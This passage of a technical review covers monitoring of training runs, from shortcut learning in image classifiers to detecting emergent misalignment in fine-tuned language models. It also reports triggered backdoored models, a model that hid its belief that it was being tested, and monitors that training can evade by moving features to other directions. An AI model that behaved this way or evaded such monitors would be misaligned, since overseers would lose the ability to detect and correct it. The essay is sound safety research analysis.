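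An early peak suggests that a network is using an easy cue, but it doesn't indicate when performance on clean data will begin to suffer. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, tried to forecast that moment without giving the predictor any clean data. Small convolutional networks learned to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in images marked with a single coloured corner pixel that revealed the label. In many runs, accuracy on clean images kept up with accuracy on marked images for a long time before falling behind. Monin defined the start of the failure as the first step at which the gap exceeded 5 percentage points and then mostly stayed above that level.

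The predictor used nine quantities from the training run, including the loss, the size of the gradient, the distance the weights had moved and the network's average confidence. It summarised each over the last 100 steps by its current value, mean, standard deviation and slope. A logistic regression then predicted whether the failure would come within the next 200 steps. It was right 74% of the time on held-out runs and 71 to 72% on two fresh sets of runs, where guessing would give 50%. The number of steps trained so far had no predictive value.

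In runs that never failed, the predictor raised a false alarm at 3% of the steps on average. Without the recent history, it did so at 75 to 82% of them, so the trend matters far more than the current values. However, the 3% rate is per step and a run can last 12,000 steps, so a developer who stopped each run at its first alarm might stop a large share of the healthy ones.

The test was also easier than real monitoring because half of the evaluation cases were close to a failure and Monin left out runs that failed within the first 500 steps. The predictor's accuracy fell to 58% on a fully connected network. A version that used only confidence and the spread of the predicted probabilities reached 65%, while one based on weights and gradients did worse than chance, at 38%. The comparisons don't include a predictor that uses only the loss and accuracy, so it isn't clear how much the other measurements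 add.

A monitor can warn of the failure in advance only if the network learns something useful before it learns the shortcut. This happened in Monin's slower runs and in the experiment with white patches. The X-ray network already showed signs of the shortcut after one epoch, so a monitor could at best have saved the rest of the run.

### Tracing an error to training images

When a network makes a mistake on a clean picture, the cause may not be in the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George put a red square in the corner of every training picture of a sheep but left the test pictures unchanged. On the test pictures, the network often mistook sheep for cows because the red square was missing. A Grad-CAM map of one such picture highlighted the sheep, which does not help find the problem.

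Their method looks for the cause in the training set. It first scores how similarly a training picture and the test picture pull on the weights $\theta$:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(\text{train}),\; \nabla_\theta L(\text{test})\big)$$

A training step on the first picture should reduce the loss on the second if $S$ is positive and increase it if $S$ is negative. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the *training* picture then gives a map of the regions responsible for the influence. For the misread sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square. In another case, a network mistook a sheep for a dog. The most harmful training pictures were one of a Dalmatian and one of a dog and a sheep together, and the map highlighted the dog.

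Bacha and George also checked that the highlighted pixels matter. When they took a single training step on a picture with only the top 10% of pixels kept, the loss on the matching test picture fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The difference was statistically significant when they kept up to 60% of the pixels.

This is more useful than a map of the test picture for a developer who wants to fix the data. But it starts from an error, and a validation set that shares the shortcut may not contain one. It is therefore better for explaining a failure than for warning of one, unless the developer has at least a few clean pictures to run at each checkpoint.

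### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what the shortcut was. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the person reading the attributions doesn't know. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a signal to the images of one class, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. In "normal" networks, this happened less than 10% of the time.

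When the researchers knew about the tag and used pictures that contained it, the attribution maps highlighted it, but they also did so for networks that ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, the similarity between the plain gradient's map and an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.71 for networks that used the tag and 0.76 for normal ones. This agrees with Clark and colleagues' results on watermarks. None of the methods reliably detected reliance on the blur, even when the researchers were looking for it.

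To study the case where the shortcut is unknown, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on pictures *without* the signal. They concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem. I find their numbers harder to interpret than this conclusion suggests.

 

For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity between the two kinds of map was only 0.32 to 0.42. However, maps from two normal networks trained from different seeds might differ just as much, and a developer would need that comparison.

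They also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Each participant rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who were not warned about possible shortcuts gave a classifier that relied on one a median rating of 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations may have made people a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who were warned, only those using TCAV, a method that tests for concepts the user names in advance, rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

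Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain information about shortcut reliance even if people can't see it. For each of three artificial shortcuts, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a separate classifier to predict from a network's explanations which group it belonged to. On simple pictures of 3D shapes, the classifier was 99 to 100% accurate when given integrated-gradients maps from new networks. It was almost as accurate when the pictures contained no shortcut and belonged to unrelated classes. On a second dataset, of flat shapes, overall accuracy was 72 to 83%.

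This is good evidence that the maps contain useful information, but it doesn't solve the developer's problem. The classifier learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut it was later tested on, so the shortcut was unknown only to the human reader. A more relevant test would train the classifier on networks that rely on squares and stripes, then check whether it recognises one that relies on noise.

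Other methods try to reduce how much the developer has to know. One clusters the attribution maps of a whole dataset, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. A cluster of horse pictures whose maps all highlight a copyright tag is easy to spot. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy, the best-known tool of this kind, performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few examples lacked the shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* criticises clustering for lacking a statistical test for the dataset as a whole, and provides one by comparing ranked image blocks. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) looks for outliers among the explanations or the model's internal concepts, then uses the suspicious examples to find more of the same kind. With all of these methods, a person still has to decide whether an unusual pattern is a shortcut.

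*Hide and Seek* (2026) suggests getting round this by tracking the features the network *should* use. The study injected a shortcut at four different rates and measured the average attribution to a fixed list of real concepts, 26 for faces and 103 for everyday scenes. Attribution to these concepts fell along with accuracy on clean data, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82. A developer could track such a list without knowing what the shortcut is. However, the study compared models trained with different shortcut rates, not checkpoints, where the size of the scores can also change because the outputs grow.

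### Perfectly confounded cues

A shortcut is hardest to distinguish from the intended feature when the two agree on every available example. In the toy last layer from the beginning, $a$ is the digit and $b$ the garment, each +1 or −1. The rules $5a + 0.5b$ and $5.5b$ give the same output, 5.5 or −5.5, on every matched picture, so their loss, accuracy and any other measure computed from the outputs and labels are also the same. On a mismatched picture with $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, the first rule gives −4.5 and the second 5.5. Attribution or patching may reveal which rule a network follows, but someone still has to specify which one is right.

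Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, supply that specification through the network's activations. They first find a direction $v$ that represents the unwanted cue, then add a penalty for relying on it:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal R + \lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\nu(z, v)^2\big]$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the ordinary loss, $z$ the activation vector, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty and $\nu$ an attribution score. The simplest score is the gradient of the output along $v$. In the toy layer, the gradient along the digit direction is 5 for the first rule and 0 for the second, so the penalty is $25\lambda$ for the first and nothing for the second. This breaks the tie.

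They tested the method, which they call reliance shaping, on a version of Waterbirds in which all 2,066 training pictures had the matching background. To find the background direction, they showed the network 64 other birds on both land and water and averaged the difference in activations, which required no bird labels. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background. It was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with a penalty on the last layer, depending on the attribution score.

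The penalties affected later monitoring differently. When the penalty used the plain gradient, a probe fitted before training could still detect the background almost perfectly, so the network kept the information but stopped using it. The most accurate penalties pushed this probe's performance towards chance, and a newly fitted nonlinear probe failed too. Some of these penalties use scores that multiply the gradient by the activation, so the network can reduce the penalty by shrinking the activation, which removes the background from the layer. Losing this information is acceptable if nobody needs it again, but a developer can no longer use the layer to check for it.

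A probe can fail even when the network still encodes the information. When Fel and colleagues kept the penalised direction fixed, training moved the background to a different direction that neither the penalty nor the original probe covered, so they recomputed the direction every 100 steps. LEACE removes a concept so that no linear probe can detect it. When it was applied at a middle layer, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a refitted linear probe's to 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again two layers later. With reliance penalties at the same layer, the original probe still scored 0.98 or higher, and worst-group accuracies were 86 to 94%.

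Fel and colleagues also tried to find the shortcut automatically, again using X-rays of collapsed lungs. In their 1,152 training images, every patient with the condition had a chest drain and no one else did. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, rate how likely each of 120 autoencoder features was to mark something other than the disease. The language model had no drain labels, and one version of the prompt asked only about spurious cues in general. With that prompt, it picked out drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. Penalising the resulting directions raised worst-group accuracy from 33.3% to at least 56.0%, the level the same classifier reached on balanced data.

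This method is the most promising answer so far to the problem of unsuspected shortcuts, but the test set had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points. The method also benefited from balanced data. The researchers computed the directions from 600 X-rays that included patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, and they chose the settings on a validation set with all four combinations of collapsed lung and drain. A hospital with no records of patients who had a collapsed lung but no drain would have neither dataset.

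## Detecting changes of character in fine-tuned language models

A fine-tuned language model can do its own task well but start to behave differently everywhere else. This differs from the problem with a classifier that relies on a shortcut, which fails at its own task once the inputs change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described the best-known case in language models, which they called emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on insecure code or harmful medical advice also recommended dangerous actions when users asked about unrelated things.

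The training loss gives little sign of a change of character, because it measures only performance on the narrow training examples, which does improve. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one kind of training data, and none improved the model's general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss.

The obvious way to detect a change of character is to question the model at every checkpoint and grade its answers. *Emergent Misalignment* did this while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data. On the medical data, the model began to make things up early in training, before it showed malicious behaviour, so made-up answers might be an early sign of malicious ones. But this method is slow, and a model may answer differently if it recognises a test. Several groups have therefore looked for the change in the model's activations.

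### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that represents a character trait, such as being evil or sycophantic (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how it works. The model answers the same questions under two kinds of instruction, one that encourages the trait and one that suppresses it. A second model grades the answers and discards any that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction. The vector is the difference between the average activations in one layer:

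$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

where $\bar h^{+}$ is the average over the answers that show the trait and $\bar h^{-}$ the average over those that don't.

To get a curve over training, a developer runs neutral reference inputs through each checkpoint $k$, averages the activations, and measures how far the average has moved along the vector since the start:

$$\Delta s_k = \big(\bar h_k - \bar h_0\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

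Suppose a layer has two neurons, with average activations of $(3, 1)$ when the trait is present and $(1, 1)$ when it is absent. The persona vector is the difference, $(2, 0)$. If fine-tuning moves the average on neutral questions from $(1.2, 0.5)$ to $(1.8, 2.5)$, the activations have moved 0.6 along the persona vector and 2.0 in a direction unrelated to the trait. The total size of the change is therefore a poor measure of how much the trait has changed.

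The vector includes everything that differs between the two sets of answers. If the evil answers are also shorter and ruder, part of the vector will represent length and rudeness. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that different ways of eliciting a trait all gave vectors that worked, but each brought out different aspects of the trait. The curve also covers only the traits that somebody thought to name.

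### Persona vectors during pretraining

To find out when these directions form, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. A model at that stage doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they gave it descriptions of a character called Alex and let it continue the story.

They tested each vector by steering, which means adding it to the activations while the model writes:

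$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical length of an activation vector in that layer, so $c = 0.5$ adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. If the vector represents the trait, adding it should make the model's answers show more of that trait.

Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. They may form even earlier, since the method needs a model that can write coherent text. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked by the end. The results were qualitatively similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

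Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the fully post-trained OLMo-3 assistant. Fine-tuning on bad advice may therefore strengthen a pattern that the model has had almost from the beginning, which would help explain why so little data can change its character. The study did not test this directly.

An early vector is still a poor tool for measuring later checkpoints. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final one, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions in such a large space score close to 0. This similarity is clearly above chance, but only about 9% of an early vector's squared length lies along the final direction ($0.3^2 = 0.09$).

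Fine-tuning changes a model less, so a fixed vector is easier to defend. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped the geometry of a range of personality traits and found it highly stable between aligned models and versions corrupted by fine-tuning. This is encouraging, but all the directions can rotate together without changing their relations to one another, and a fixed vector would miss that rotation.

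### Trait-space monitoring

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build an alarm and measured its error rates. They tracked seven traits at once: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, so there were no answers to filter.

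They then fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded how far the average activation had moved along each of the seven directions. To measure the model's behavior directly, they asked it 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers were misaligned.

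For each model, a random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees) learned to estimate the share of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. Its training data came from runs on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture containing some harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics problems. The test used 468 checkpoints from three other datasets, and 217 of them were dangerous.

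| Input to the predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms at safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Main direction of drift only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| One persona vector (evil) | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The training loss did badly, as expected. The single persona vector caught almost as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven traits but raised far more false alarms. Some of that gap comes from the predictor, because the persona figures are for a linear one. With a random forest, the same vector missed 14.7% of dangerous checkpoints and had a false alarm rate of 8.4%. The seven traits did no better than the persona vector when both used a linear predictor.

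A single measure of drift is sometimes not enough to identify a harmful change of character, because harmless fine-tuning also moves a model's activations. In two of the four models, training on mathematics problems moved the activations in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Two runs of the Llama model ended up equally far along the main direction of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The two runs had different profiles across the seven traits.

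The choice of traits also matters. Replacing them with seven unrelated concepts, such as formality and humour, raised the share of missed checkpoints to 36.9%, and using seven random directions raised it to 43.9%. In a more demanding test, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model twice on the same questions about extreme sports, once with reckless answers and once with sensible ones. The sensible answers moved the Llama model's activations 72% as far as the reckless ones did, but the predicted share of misaligned answers was only 21% as high. This is good evidence that the monitor responds to the content of the training data and not just to the fact of training.

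However, the trait names shouldn't be taken too literally. Three of the seven traits (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility) were enough to reproduce every decision on the test data, and the most useful traits differed from model to model. A rise along the power-seeking direction doesn't establish that the model has begun to seek power.

### Lead time and false alarms

The monitor gives very little advance warning. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. The longest average lead was ten steps, or one checkpoint, for the Llama model on risky financial advice.

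Even those differences are partly noise. If all 72 answers are usable, four misaligned ones make 5.6% and five make 6.9%, so a single answer can change when a run counts as dangerous. The method detects a change only after it has happened, so it doesn't meet the standard for early warnings set out for collapsing representations. Nghiem and colleagues say much the same, and recommend using it to decide, with little compute, which checkpoints to test properly.

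Almost half of the test checkpoints were dangerous, so 213 of the 218 alarms were correct. If one checkpoint in 100 were dangerous, then among 10,000 checkpoints the monitor would catch about 98 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 198 false alarms at the other 9,900. Only a third of its alarms would be correct. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.4 to 4.4%, which puts the share of correct alarms between about 18 and 71%. For the single persona vector with its linear predictor, the share would be under 4%.

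A third is quite good if an alarm only leads to 72 more questions. It would be a bad reason to stop a run.

Counting by checkpoint may also be unfair to the monitor. All five of its false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so a developer might well have found them useful. It raised none in the 12 runs that stayed safe, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 22% per run. All 12 runs also used the same dataset of number sequences, which makes them less informative than 12 varied runs.

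The choice of predictor also affects the false-alarm rate. On the calibration data, gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, did slightly better than the random forest on one of the two measures and slightly worse on the other. On the test data, it missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms at 11.6% of safe ones. If one checkpoint in 100 were dangerous, about 8% of its alarms would be true. The calibration results would have given a developer little reason to expect such a difference between the two methods.

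### Limits of the calibration

The low error rates depend heavily on the runs used to fit the predictor. Two of the three test datasets consisted of bad professional or financial advice, and the calibration data already included bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left all three advice datasets out of the calibration data and added the other available ones, including reckless advice on extreme sports, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme sports data, it missed 68.0%, including every dangerous checkpoint in three of the four models. The calibration data for the fourth model, Mistral, still had plenty of dangerous examples from the insecure code and harmful requests, and the monitor missed only 1.9% of its dangerous checkpoints. So the monitor can recognise a new kind of harmful data, but apparently only if it was fitted on enough dangerous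 checkpoints of some kind.

The monitor also works less well when the model or training method changes. It missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when the runs updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. It missed all of them when applied without refitting to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and refitting on that model's own runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and refitting did not properly fix this.

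Refitting requires many tests, because the calibration for each model took 12 fine-tuning runs with 13 checkpoints each, and all 156 checkpoints needed the full set of questions. Monitoring a new run saves at most 13 such tests, so a developer would need at least 12 further runs of the same kind to save as many tests as the calibration used. The method makes sense for a company that fine-tunes the same model repeatedly, but for a single run it is simpler to question every checkpoint.

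Hidden behaviour is harder to detect. Betley and colleagues also trained models that became misaligned only when a prompt contained a trigger. Such models might look normal on neutral reference inputs without the trigger. Nghiem and colleagues leave these cases to future work.

Developers can also use internal features to prevent the change. *BLOCK-EM* penalised a model for strengthening a small set of features linked to misalignment and cut emergent misalignment by up to 95%, without making the model worse at its task. As with reliance shaping, training against a measure may make it less reliable, because the model can learn to produce the same behaviour in another way.

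### Current practice at AI developers

Anthropic has moved its interpretability work towards this kind of monitoring. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including catching misaligned behaviour as it happens in training and deployment. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning may reveal less.

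Some of the team's tools translate activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Unlike persona vectors, this method doesn't require anyone to choose the traits in advance. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly.

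In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, including the interpretability company Goodfire. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire will place researchers inside OpenAI, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". It will report primarily to OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which need not make the monitoring less useful but does make it less independent. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access is also narrower than OpenAI had promised.

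Ai2, the institute behind the OLMo models, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had used Ai2's published training data and code to predict how preference training would change a model's behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and test fixes. Tracing unwanted behaviour to specific examples is more useful to a developer than only detecting it, since it suggests what data to remove.

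Another of the four organisations, the evaluator METR, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and will be able to sample checkpoints from it. Nghiem and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether their seven directions would detect a change of character in such a run.
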